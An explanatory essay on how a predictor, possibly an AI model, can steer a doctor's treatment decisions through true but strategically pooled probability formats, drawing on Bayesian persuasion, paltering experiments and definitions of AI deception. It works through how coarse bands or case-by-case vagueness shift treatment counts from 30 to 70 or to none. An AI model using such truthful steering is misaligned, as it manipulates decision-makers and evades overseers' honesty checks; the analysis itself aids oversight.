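# How a truthful predictor can steer a decision-maker through its choice of uncertainty format

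## The predictor, the decision-maker and the format between them

Many decisions under uncertainty are split between a predictor and a decision-maker. The predictor, usually a statistical or machine-learning model, estimates the probability of an event, such as a patient having a disease or a card payment being fraudulent. The decision-maker, usually a person, reads the estimate, weighs the possible outcomes and acts. A format is the rule that turns the predictor's estimate into the message the decision-maker sees. For example, a weather service whose model puts the chance of rain at 62% can publish "62%", "between 50% and 75%" or "rain more likely than not". All three are true, but the choice between them affects who takes an umbrella.

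Whoever controls the format therefore has some influence over the decision, even without lying. Economists study this kind of influence as Bayesian persuasion, and call the predictor the sender and the decision-maker the receiver. Often there is also an overseer, who audits the predictor or sets its rules. The overseer can be a hospital, a regulator or the decision-maker.

### Who estimates and who weighs

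Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, turned the split into an economic model. A decision-maker chooses an action whose payoff depends on a state of the world they cannot yet see. Prediction supplies a signal about that state. "Judgment" is the work of finding out what each action would be worth in each state, and it takes time and effort. In one example, a bank looks at a card transaction. The choice would be easy if the bank knew whether the payment was honest. If it is unsure, it must also know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying out on a fraud, and a fraud probability does not contain that information. Radiology has the same structure. A machine might give a liver mass a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but somebody still has to work out what a biopsy is worth in either case.

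The model assumes that only humans can judge outcomes, because no AI at the time could work out a person's utility function. But the division of labour only requires that the person has the authority to weigh the outcomes, whether or not a machine could imitate the weighing. Better prediction does not remove the need for this judgement. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that even a well-supported prediction does not determine the action, which also depends on objectives, acceptable risks and the available alternatives.

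Some institutions' rules separate the predictor from the decision-maker. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks to food and feed, while the European Commission makes the risk-management decisions and explains them. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) describe this arrangement in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. In medicine, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) compares giving machine predictions to physicians who prescribe antibiotics with letting a rule prescribe based on those predictions. The paper treats the first as the more realistic test, arguing that replacing the human completely is often neither desirable nor feasible.

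*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), an AI safety paper, analyses a system whose probabilities, given enough data and computation, approach those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner on observable statements that the data can settle. The paper notes that such a system, though designed for honesty, might still have deductions in its hidden layers that never appear in its natural-language outputs.

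### How the weighing fixes an action threshold

Consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, write P for the profit from treating someone who has the disease and L for the loss from treating someone who does not. If the patient's risk is p, treatment brings an expected profit of p × P and an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. The doctor should treat when the first exceeds the second, which happens when

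p > L / (L + P).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability at which the doctor is indifferent between acting and not acting. Suppose a missed case is 1.5 times as bad as a needless treatment. Then P is 1.5, L is 1, and the threshold is 1/2.5, or 0.4. A doctor who breaks ties in favour of treatment will treat whenever the risk is at least 0.4.

We can also work backwards from a person's threshold to their values. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk. He is counting a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Clinicians' thresholds differ widely by disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria, which kills quickly, when it is not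 very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Thresholds also differ between people facing the same disease. Rousson and Zumbrunn call the ratio of L to P "typically subjective", and it cannot be determined from data about the patient's risk.

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) trace this idea to a model by Pauker and Kassirer. They report that clinicians have not used the model widely because its thresholds often look implausibly far from those seen in practice. They attribute part of the mismatch to misapplication. The formula requires the probability of the disease and the harm it does to be independent, which fails when doctors define a disease by the events that treatment is meant to prevent. They suggest that another part comes from leaving out how the individual patient values benefits and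 harms. The threshold is best read as a standard for consistent decisions, and actual doctors will depart from it.

### A clinic with 100 patients

In a small example, a clinic has 100 patients who may have the same illness, and a predictor has estimated each one's risk. The doctor has the threshold of 0.4 and knows only what the predictor's message conveys about each patient. If a needless treatment counts as a loss of 1, treating a patient of risk p is worth 1.5p − (1 − p), which equals 2.5 × (p − 0.4). Dividing by 2.5 doesn't change any decision, so the value can be simplified to p − 0.4.

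| Predicted risk | Patients | Ill on average | Worth of treating one | Treated on exact probabilities | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | +0.1 | 20 | 2 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | +0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 31 | | 30 | 6 |

Given exact probabilities, the doctor treats 30 patients, for a total gain of 6. On average, 18 of the 30 are ill and 12 are not, while 13 ill patients go untreated. These errors result from uncertainty, and the doctor could not avoid them by using the forecasts better. A doctor who knew who was ill would treat all 31 ill patients and gain 18.6.

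Without a predictor, the doctor would have to assign every patient the average risk of 31%. That is below the 40% threshold for treatment, so the doctor would treat nobody and gain nothing; treating all 100 would lose 9. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of information as the improvement it allows a perfectly rational decision-maker over the best choice made without it. By that measure, the exact probabilities are worth 6 to this doctor.

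The same forecasts are also useful to doctors with other values. A colleague who considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment has a threshold of 0.2 and would treat 60 of the same patients, though both doctors read the forecasts correctly.

### Forecasts, messages and beliefs

The fine forecast is the most detailed probability the predictor has for a case. For each of the clinic's ten riskiest patients, it is 80%. The message is what the doctor receives about a patient, such as the figure "80%" or the word "high". The format is the rule that turns fine forecasts into messages, for example "high" for every forecast of 50% or more and "low" for the rest. Under this rule, the 50% patients and the 80% patients get the same label. Giving the same message to cases with different fine forecasts is called pooling, or coarsening.

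After reading a message the doctor has a posterior belief, meaning a probability of illness that takes the message into account. Bayes' rule gives it in one line:

P(ill | message) = P(message | ill) × P(ill) / P(message).

On average, 18 of the clinic's 31 ill patients are labelled "high", as are 30 of all 100 patients, so the doctor's belief that a patient labelled "high" is ill is (18/31) × 0.31 / 0.30, or 60%. An easier way to get this posterior belief is to average the fine forecasts in the pool. For "low", that average is 13 in 70, about 19%. Since 60% is above the threshold and 19% is below it, this doctor treats the same 30 patients as before and loses nothing from the pooling.

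To do this calculation, the doctor has to know the rule behind the label and how common each kind of patient is. Hullman and colleagues observe that real decision-makers seldom have such complete knowledge. They conclude that the posterior probability is the most informative of all messages carrying probabilistic information about the outcome, because a rational reader can act on it directly. This holds only if the reader has no relevant information that the model lacks, a condition the clinic meets by assumption. A doctor who has noticed something at the bedside can do worse by applying a threshold to the model's number than by trusting what he or she saw.

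To be usable in this way, a probability should be calibrated, meaning that the event happens in a fraction p of all cases given the forecast p. Of the clinic's 40 patients at 10%, four should be ill on average. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* writes this condition as P[Y = 1 | S = r] = r, where S is the model's risk estimate and Y = 1 means the event occurs. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this level of calibration "moderate". They dismiss as utopian a stricter level, which would require the right risk for every possible combination of patient characteristics. Even a good forecast is therefore an average over people who differ in ways the predictor has missed.

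The informativeness of a predictor's messages is how well they separate high-risk from low-risk cases, and calibration does not guarantee it. Van Calster and colleagues draw a similar distinction between calibration and discrimination, which is a model's ability to give higher risks to patients who have the event than to those who do not. A predictor that reported "31%" for each of the clinic's 100 patients would be calibrated but would not separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

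### The formats a predictor can choose among

The most direct format is an exact probability, such as "30%" for a patient whose risk is 30%. A band gives the same range of risk, such as "10% to 30%", for several kinds of patient.

A prediction set lists outcomes instead of giving probabilities, and should contain the true outcome with a stated frequency. Its coverage is the share of cases in which it does. Hullman and colleagues describe a telehealth doctor looking at a photograph of a skin condition, for whom the set might be "melanoma or psoriasis". The set focuses attention on a few possibilities but does not show which is more likely, so the doctor cannot compare it with a threshold without other knowledge. For quantities, the equivalent is an interval, such as "two to five days in hospital".

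A single summary reduces the forecast to one value, such as the most likely outcome or the average. "Most likely not ill" is a correct summary for the patient at 30% and for a patient at 10%. Finally, the predictor chooses the wording. "A 30% chance of illness" and "a 70% chance of no illness" state the same fact, and "illness is possible but less likely than not" conveys it without a number.

Official practice offers an even wider range of formats. Hart and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of expression that an EFSA assessment can produce, from a conclusion with no mention of uncertainty, through verbal descriptions and approximate probabilities, to a full probability distribution and a two-dimensional one. They found limited evidence on how best to communicate these, and they want future studies to include risk managers because the way uncertainty is communicated may change the conclusions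 risk managers reach. A predictor can also fix one format in advance for every case, or choose a format for each case after seeing its fine forecast.

### How far true messages can move the doctor

False numbers can change how many people receive treatment. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation study of two million UK patients that compared two models for predicting cardiovascular disease over ten years. The models ranked patients almost equally well. At the usual cut-off of 20%, the well-calibrated model, QRISK2-2011, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention. NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

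The effect there came from miscalibration, which comparing forecasts with outcomes reveals. Steering means choosing a format for the action it will produce, and it does not require miscalibration. If the predictor reports exact probabilities, the clinic's doctor treats 30 patients. The predictor can make that number anything from 0 to 70 by grouping patients under shared messages, all of them true, even if the doctor knows the grouping rule and applies Bayes' rule correctly.

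## Steering told apart from lying, withholding and informing

Suppose the maker of the clinic's predictor earns a fee for every treatment. The predictor reports one of two bands, "below 30%" or "30% or more", instead of exact probabilities. The upper band covers 60 patients, of whom 27 are ill on average, so the doctor believes each has a 45% chance of illness. This is above the 40% threshold, so the doctor treats all 60. With exact probabilities, the doctor would have treated only 30. The 30 extra patients each have a 30% risk, and treating each one reduces the doctor's total gain by 0.1, so the total falls from 6 to 3.

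The predictor has steered the doctor. Steering has five conditions:

1. The predictor holds a fine forecast for the case.
2. Several formats are open to it.
3. Every message it sends is true under its public meaning.
4. Its choice of format depends on the action the format will produce.
5. That action can differ from the one the decision-maker would take on the fine forecast.

### What each condition rules out

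The first two conditions concern whether the predictor could have reported something else. If its model could only separate patients below 30% from the rest, it could report nothing more precise than the band. If a hospital rule prescribed the two bands, the predictor would have no choice of format, and any question about steering would concern whoever wrote the rule.

Applying the third condition requires a test of truth. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, provides one for messages whose accepted meaning is a set of possible states of the world. A message is true if the set contains the actual state and a lie if it doesn't. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the actual state. If we treat the fine forecast as the state, "30% or more" is true of a patient at 80%, but it is not the whole truth. Calling a patient at 30% "high risk" is a lie if the clinic has published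 a cut-off of 50% for that label. If "high risk" has no accepted meaning, the message is neither true nor a lie on Sobel's account, and the third condition fails. An overseer therefore has to publish a meaning for every label before applying the definition.

The fourth condition concerns what the predictor's use of bands depends on. If the predictor would go back to exact probabilities without the fee, the fee explains the bands. The condition fails if the predictor would use the same bands whatever the doctor did with them.

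Whether the fifth condition holds depends on the reader. The colleague with a threshold of 0.2 treats the same 60 patients whether the predictor gives bands or exact probabilities, so the bands cannot steer that colleague. They also cannot steer a doctor who ignores the predictor.

The fifth condition compares the bands with the fine forecast. One could instead compare them with having no predictor, and by that standard the doctor has no complaint, since the bands are worth 3 and no information is worth 0. Sobel considers a similar benchmark for deception and rejects it. He defines a message as deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. A partial disclosure can therefore bring the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth and still be deceptive, if full disclosure was possible.

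The clinic example fits his formula. After reading "30% or more", the doctor assigns probability 1/2 to a forecast of 30%, 1/3 to 50% and 1/6 to 80%. If the patient's forecast is 30%, this belief is an equal mixture of the truth and a distribution that excludes it. Reporting the exact figure would have removed that distribution.

Steering is narrower than deception in this sense. The band also blurs the doctor's belief about a patient at 80%, but that isn't steering, because the doctor treats that patient either way. Sobel uses a separate term, damage, for messages that leave the receiver with a worse payoff than another message would have. The band damages the doctor only in the 30 cases at 30%. Damage does not require the fourth condition, so a careless format can also cause it.

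### Fixed formats and case-by-case choice

The two bands are a fixed format because the predictor sets the rule before seeing any patient and applies it to all of them. A doctor who knows the rule forms a correct belief about the group, that 45% of the patients in the upper band are ill.

When the predictor chooses the format case by case, it sees the fine forecast before choosing. It might report "50%" and "80%" exactly but describe each patient at 30% as "somewhere between 30% and 80%", which is also true. Sobel calls a receiver credulous if they believe a message's literal meaning and infer nothing from the sender's choice to send it. A credulous doctor would average over the 60 patients in that range, get 45% and treat. But only the patients at 30% ever get this message, so the doctor's belief is 15 points too high.

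A doctor who had noticed the habit would read the vague range as 30% and leave those patients untreated. Fixed bands influence even a doctor who knows the rule, because patients at 30% and at 80% get the same label and the doctor can't tell them apart. Both kinds of choice can be steering. With a fixed format, the predictor chooses the rule because of the actions it will lead to across all the patients.

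### Lying and paltering

The philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguished lying from misleading in a 2012 book. According to *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that people lie when they say something they believe to be false in a context where they vouch for its truth, setting aside slips of the tongue, metaphor, hyperbole and irony. Her example of misleading without lying is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", which was true in the present tense because the relationship had ended. A predictor lies if it reports "45%" as the exact forecast for a patient at 30%, but not if it puts that patient in the band "30% or more", so a rule against false statements would not prevent the second report.

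Psychologists call Clinton's technique paltering. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define it as the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. In their main face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of land that was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. Trained confederates played buyers who planned to develop the land commercially. When asked about their plans, some buyers admitted this, some claimed to be planning housing, and others paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

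| Buyer's answer | Lowest price the seller would accept, on average | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Buyer's honesty, rated 1 to 7 after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.64 million | 92% | 5.99 |
| Palter | $46.46 million | 8% | 2.98 |
| Lie | $45.23 million | 3% | 2.32 |

The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant. The palter, a true statement, had almost as much effect as the lie, and the sellers resented it about as much once they knew about it.

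People who palter judge themselves more kindly than their counterparts do. In an online negotiation between 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers rated it at 2.8. In another experiment, 550 people chose between the truth and one misleading answer about a used car. When the misleading answer was a palter, 71% chose it, compared with 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie offered a better chance of a sale.

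A separate survey of 184 executives found that 52% paltered in at least some of their negotiations, while 21% lied. The survey needs some caution because three of Francesca Gino's four co-authors on the paper report, in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, that she helped collect the survey data, though not the data for the other studies. The fourth answered "don't know".

Palterers use true statements to create a false belief, such as "this buyer will build houses". Choosing the format case by case also creates a false belief in an unsuspecting doctor, and a language model that composes its own sentences could palter as a person does. The fixed bands can steer without a false belief. The experiments therefore bear on steering only where the reader does not know how the predictor picks its messages. Their misleading statements were also about plans and cars rather than probabilities.

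Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is any better than lying. Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that it is not, outside special contexts. According to Webber's (2023) summary of her reasons, the two need not differ in intention, in outcome or even much in means. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, answers that they damage credibility differently, because we can still trust someone who misleads us to assert only what they believe. Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, takes the opposite view from Webber, arguing that misleading is generally worse because it exploits a greater trust by relying on us to infer more than the speaker said.

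Webber's point is useful in the clinic. If a steering predictor reports "30% or more", the doctor can still conclude that the patient is not one of the 40 at 10%, whereas the same report from a lying predictor would not let the doctor rule out anyone. Rees's objection applies more to the vague range, which depends on the doctor inferring more than it states, than to the fixed bands.

### Withholding, simplifying and nudging

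Every coarse message withholds something, so steering and withholding overlap. In plain withholding, though, the predictor sends nothing about a patient, so the doctor knows that a forecast is missing and can ask for it. A band gives the doctor something to act on, which makes asking less likely. Rogers and colleagues similarly distinguish paltering from lying by omission, which is passive and succeeds only if the other person already holds a mistaken belief or fails to ask the right question. Silence can still be a message. If the predictor stayed silent only about patients at 30%, a doctor who knew this would learn as much from the silence as from the number.

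Honest simplification is not steering, because it does not meet the fourth condition. A predictor may round to whole percentages because doctors read them faster. Rounding 39.6% to 40% would lead the doctor to treat, but the predictor would have rounded the same way if the treatment threshold had been different.

Nudges are closer to steering. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, describe nudge policies as changing how options are presented without changing the options or incentives. A form with the "treat" box already ticked is a nudge, but if the exact forecast is printed beside the box, the predictor has not steered through its format. A benevolent choice of format, such as a coarse band meant to protect doctors from their own mistakes, counts as steering if it meets the five conditions, whether or not it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics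 of Manipulation* reports wide agreement among medical ethicists that manipulation undermines consent, but far less agreement on which influences are manipulative, and nudges are the most disputed case.

### Four hard cases

If a designer copies the two bands from an older product as a default and they happen to increase treatments, the designer has not steered, because nobody chose the bands for that effect. A designer who learns of the effect and keeps the bands because of it is steering. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several grounds for attributing intention to an AI system, including its designers' intentions and its foreseeable effects, and compares the foreseeable-effects ground to negligence. Negligence seems the right charge against a designer who never checked what the bands did. An overseer who measures only the number of treatments cannot tell that designer from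 one who kept the bands for their effect.

The next predictor has no intention in the ordinary sense, because its developers trained it only on later outcomes. Whether it meets the fourth condition depends on which outcomes they used. If they scored it on whether each patient proved to be ill, the doctor's action did not affect the score. The condition holds if they scored it on whether the clinic billed for a treatment, because training then favoured formats that lead doctors to treat. Even a well-meant score, such as the patient's later health, depends partly on what the doctor does.

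Several definitions of AI deception also leave out intention. *AI Deception* (2023) looks for regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs and result from optimising for something other than truth. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explicitly includes true statements and strategic omission. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) is stricter, requiring an intentional act and likely significant harm. The clinic's doctor is worse off whether or not the predictor intended anything by its bands, which favours leaving intention out. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives and intent separately, and notes that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so.

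Suppose the doctor asked for bands. If the doctor also set the cut-off, the predictor had no choice to make. If the doctor left it open, they agreed to a coarse report but not to a particular cut-off, and the predictor can still choose between 30%, which leads to 60 treatments, and 50%, which leads to 30.

The hardest case is steering towards what the decision-maker would endorse. Suppose a rushed doctor who sees exact numbers treats everyone above 25%, but on reflection endorses a threshold of 40%. The predictor instead labels forecasts under 50% "low" and the rest "high". Patients labelled "low" have an average risk of 19%, so the doctor leaves those at 30% untreated, and the gain, measured by the 40% threshold, rises from 3 to 6. This meets all five conditions for steering, because the doctor would have acted differently on the exact numbers, though the doctor might be grateful for it.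 But the predictor has to be right about the doctor's considered values. If the considered threshold were really 20%, the same labels would leave untreated 30 patients whom the doctor would want to treat, nine of them ill on average.

### From true messages to a free choice

A defender of the predictor could argue as follows:

1. Every message is true and calibrated.
2. A doctor who understands such messages gets no false beliefs from them.
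3. The doctor draws the conclusions and applies the doctor's own threshold.
4. Anyone who acts without false beliefs and by their own threshold has kept the choice for themselves.

The conclusion would be that the choice stays with the doctor. The fixed bands satisfy the first three premises. Even if the predictor labels the upper band with its average, "45%", the label is calibrated, because 27 of the 60 patients in that band are ill. A doctor who knows the rule is not mistaken about anything, and nobody has tampered with the threshold.

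The fourth premise fails. The doctor has the same values in both versions of the clinic and applies their own threshold correctly in each, but gives 30 treatments in one and 60 in the other. The predictor determines which by choosing what information the doctor receives. If the predictor chooses the format case by case and the doctor doesn't suspect it, the argument fails earlier, at the second premise.

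The defender can appeal to an argument that Jonathan Adler finds in Kant, recounted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Rational people are fully responsible for the inferences they draw, so a speaker's duties extend only to what they said. Saul replies that a mugger is just as guilty even if the victim wandered through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The reviewer is unconvinced because misleading someone requires that person to form a false belief, while mugging doesn't require the victim to do anything.

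The reviewer has a point about ordinary misleading, where a more careful listener could have noticed what Clinton left out. But this does little to excuse a predictor with fixed bands, because the doctor has already drawn the best inference the message allows and cannot be blamed for carelessness. The doctor could refuse to use the predictor, but would then gain 0 instead of 3. Sobel describes the same problem, where a receiver may know that some messages will lead to worse decisions and still have no better option than to listen.

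Influence alone cannot be the wrong, because every report needs some format and any format affects what people do. Both rounded and exact numbers influence the doctor, for example. This is why the definition does not mention influence. Its fourth and fifth conditions single out formats that the predictor chose for their effect on the action and that can move the action away from the one the fine forecast supports.

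The reply does expose a weakness in the fifth condition, which assumes that the fine forecast would lead the doctor to one particular action. Some doctors might treat when told "a 30% chance of illness" but not when told "a 70% chance of no illness", so their action would depend on how the forecast is worded. An overseer could avoid this problem by recording the doctor's considered threshold in advance and using it as the baseline. The rushed doctor's "low" and "high" labels would then no longer count as steering, because they lead to the actions that the threshold supports.

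## How grouping cases changes actions

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a model for working out how far the clinic's predictor can move a doctor who knows its grouping rule. The sender first commits to a rule that turns what it learns into messages. The receiver, who knows the rule, reads the message, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. The sender cannot change or hide a message once the rule has produced it.

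"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor uncovered nothing, the judge would always acquit, and if the prosecutor uncovered everything, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge correctly gives each of them a 50% chance of guilt and convicts all 60, even though the judge knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

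### One constraint and a picture

The judge's beliefs must average to the prior, the belief held before any message arrives. Here, 60 defendants at 50% and 40 at 0% average 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other constraint, so some rule for sending messages can produce any set of beliefs with the right average.

A graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief then shows the best rule. The prosecutor's graph is a step, with a payoff of 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 for beliefs of 50% or more. A rule with two messages picks two points on the graph, and its average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior. The highest payoff any rule can reach is the height, at the prior, of the concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph, like a string pulled tight over it. The prosecutor's envelope rises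 in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at 50%, so at the prior of 30% its height is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) traces this technique to Aumann and Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s while studying arms control negotiations for the US government.

### From 30 treatments to 70, or to none

The clinic's predictor has a fine-grained forecast for each patient, but no certainty about who is ill. The model allows for this if, as Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest, the most informative finding available to the sender is treated as the unknown fact. The sender then chooses how coarsely to report that finding.

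Suppose again that the predictor's maker earns a fee for each treatment. The doctor treats everyone who shares a message if their average risk is at least 40%. The worth of treating them, p − 0.4 for each patient, must therefore add up to zero or more. The ten patients at 80% and the twenty at 50% contribute 6. Each patient at 30% uses up 0.1 of this and each patient at 10% uses up 0.3, so the predictor can add all thirty of the former and ten of the latter:

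10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.1 − 30 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.3 = 0.

That makes 70 patients, of whom 8 + 10 + 9 + 1 = 28 are ill on average. The message "40%" is true of the group, and the doctor treats all of them. The other 30 patients get the message "10%". No rule can get more patients treated, because this one adds the patients with the highest risk first and stops when the group's average falls to exactly 40%. Using several messages wouldn't help, since each treated group would have to reach 40% by itself.

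The predictor has to pick ten of the forty patients at 10%. It can draw lots or use something unrelated to the illness, such as the last digit of the record number. If it had to give all forty the same message, it could get only 60 treatments, the same number as the band "30% or more" produces. The result also depends on the doctor treating at exactly 40%. If the doctor required more than 40%, the predictor could add nine low-risk patients instead of ten, and the doctor would treat 69.

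Steering the doctor is easier when the predictor's maker profits from fewer treatments. The predictor reports "31%" for everyone, which is true on average and below the treatment threshold, so the doctor treats nobody.

| What the predictor reports | Treated | Treated who are ill | Ill but untreated | Doctor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact forecasts | 30 | 18 | 13 | 6 |
| "30% or more" or "below 30%" | 60 | 27 | 4 | 3 |
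| "40%" for 70 patients, "10%" for 30 | 70 | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| "31%" for everyone | 0 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

Both extremes leave the doctor no better off than without a predictor. Yet the maker of the "40%" rule could truthfully advertise that it reduces the number of ill patients who go untreated from 13 to 3, without mentioning that it also adds 30 needless treatments. By the doctor's own weighing, the harm of those treatments is greater than the benefit of treating ten more ill patients.

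### Better predictors can steer further

If the predictor knew exactly who was ill, it could group all 31 ill patients with enough healthy ones to bring the average risk down to 40%. The group would contain 31/0.4 = 77.5 patients on average, with a lottery deciding whether to include a 78th. This is the prosecutor's problem with different numbers, and the envelope gives the same answer, 0.31/0.4 = 0.775. The doctor's gain is again 0, but it would be 18.6 if the predictor told the doctor who was ill.

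A less precise predictor can steer the doctor less. If it could only separate patients at 50% or more from the rest, it would have 30 patients averaging 60% and 70 averaging about 19%. It could add 28 patients from the second group to the first without the average falling below 40%, so the doctor would treat 58. A predictor that knew only the clinic's overall rate of 31% could not get this doctor to treat anyone.

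Better information never shrinks the range, because the predictor can always ignore some of it. Improving the model's accuracy therefore increases both how much the doctor could gain from honest reports and how far the predictor could steer the doctor's decisions.

### Which reports the fine forecasts allow

The clinic's fine forecasts run from 10% to 80%, so the predictor cannot truthfully tell the doctor that a group's risk is 0%. Drawing the envelope between 10% and 80% accounts for this limit and gives (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.40 − 0.10) = 0.7, or the 70 treatments found above.

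The same calculation fails for a doctor with a threshold of 60%. It gives 0.21/0.50 = 0.42, or 42 treatments, but the true maximum is 30. The patients at 80% and 50% average exactly 60% together, so adding anyone else would bring the average below the threshold. Reaching 42 would require the remaining 58 patients to all be at 10%, and the clinic has only 40 of those. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that an envelope drawn over averages gives only an upper bound.

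The reports must be a mean-preserving contraction of the fine forecasts. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) construct one by taking some fraction of the cases at each fine forecast, pooling these fractions, and reporting each pool's average. For the 70 treatments, the predictor takes all the patients at 80%, 50% and 30% and a quarter of those at 10%. Any rule that reports true averages works like this, because each of its messages covers some fraction of the cases at each forecast. Any such pooling plan can also serve as a rule, so the possible reports are exactly the mean-preserving contractions. Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, trace the result back to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1929 and Blackwell in 1951.

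There is also a numerical test. Let F(t) be the share of reports at or below t, and G(t) the share of fine forecasts at or below t. The reports are possible if, for every x between 0 and 1,

∫₀ˣ F(t) dt ≤ ∫₀ˣ G(t) dt, with equality at x = 1.

Each integral is the average amount by which the figures fall short of x, where a figure above x has a shortfall of zero. At x = 0.3, the clinic's fine forecasts fall short by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The imaginary plan with 58 patients at 10% falls short by 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.116, which is more than 0.08, so no truthful rule can produce it. The plan with 70 treatments has 30 patients at 10% and falls short by only 0.06. In *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) use these integrals to build a method for solving persuasion problems.

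### Why pooling never helps a doctor who updates correctly

Blackwell's theorem compares two sources of information about the same unknown fact. Every decision-maker who maximises expected utility, whatever their options and values, does at least as well with the first source as with the second exactly when the second can be produced by merging or randomly scrambling the first's messages. In the version Curello and Sinander give for decisions that depend only on an average, such as the doctor's, one set of reports is less informative than another exactly when it is a mean-preserving contraction of the other.

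One direction of the theorem is that exact forecasts cannot be worth less than grouped ones. A doctor who receives exact forecasts can apply the predictor's grouping rule to them and then act as if only the group averages were known.

In the clinic example, treating a patient with risk p has an expected gain of p − 0.4, and not treating has a gain of 0. Suppose one patient has a 10% risk and another has an 80% risk. With separate forecasts, the doctor treats only the second and expects to gain 0.4. With a pooled forecast, both have a 45% risk, so the doctor treats both and expects to gain 0.05 from each, or 0.1 in total. The total is 0.3 lower because the doctor now treats the first patient, for whom the expected gain is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3.

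Pooling doesn't make decisions worse if everyone in the group is on the same side of the threshold, as with the "high" and "low" labels that divide the clinic's patients at 50%. The theorem also doesn't rank two coarse formats when neither can be made by merging or scrambling the other's messages; which is better then depends on the doctor's values. It doesn't apply to readers who misuse exact numbers, like the rushed doctor who treated everyone above 25%.

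### Is a deployed model committed to its rule?

The figure of 70 depends on the predictor keeping to its rule. If it could choose any number for each patient after seeing the fine forecast, with nobody checking, it would report "40%" for all 100 patients to earn the most fees. A doctor who expected this would learn nothing from the message, stick with an estimate of 31% and treat nobody.

Economists call such free and unverifiable messages cheap talk. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) summarises a result by Lipnowski and Ravid for senders whose payoff does not depend on the unknown fact. Under cheap talk, such a sender's best payoff is the quasiconcave envelope, the lowest curve on or above the payoff graph that never falls and then rises again. The fee-earning predictor's payoff graph never falls, so the envelope is the graph itself, and the predictor's best payoff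 at 31% is zero.

A deployed model with fixed weights is only partly committed. Fixing the weights, which are the numbers set by training, fixes how the model responds to a given input, apart from any randomness in its sampling. But the doctor also has to know the rule, and cannot work it out by looking at the weights. A model with fixed weights could still be vague about patients at 30% and exact about everyone else. Its maker could also change the instructions sent with each case, rewrite the output with other software, or replace the model later.

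A published table that assigns a message to every forecast and is backed by a contract or a regulator comes much closer to what the theory assumes. Kamenica and Gentzkow give similar examples, including school grading policies and clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling anyone. Kamenica adds that a school can know its students' abilities before it chooses the policy, as long as the policy is public and the student body is large.

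The doctor may not need to see the whole rule. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, suppose that the receiver can observe only how often the sender uses each message. In their example, 30% of a dealer's cars are good and a buyer wants at least a 50% chance of a good one. Like the prosecutor, the dealer would do best with a test that passes 60% of the cars, including all the good ones. But the dealer values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one, so it could gain by failing all the good cars and passing bad ones instead, while still passing 60%. A buyer who expects this buys nothing. A school with the same proportions of strong and weak students would have no reason to make such a swap if it gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one.

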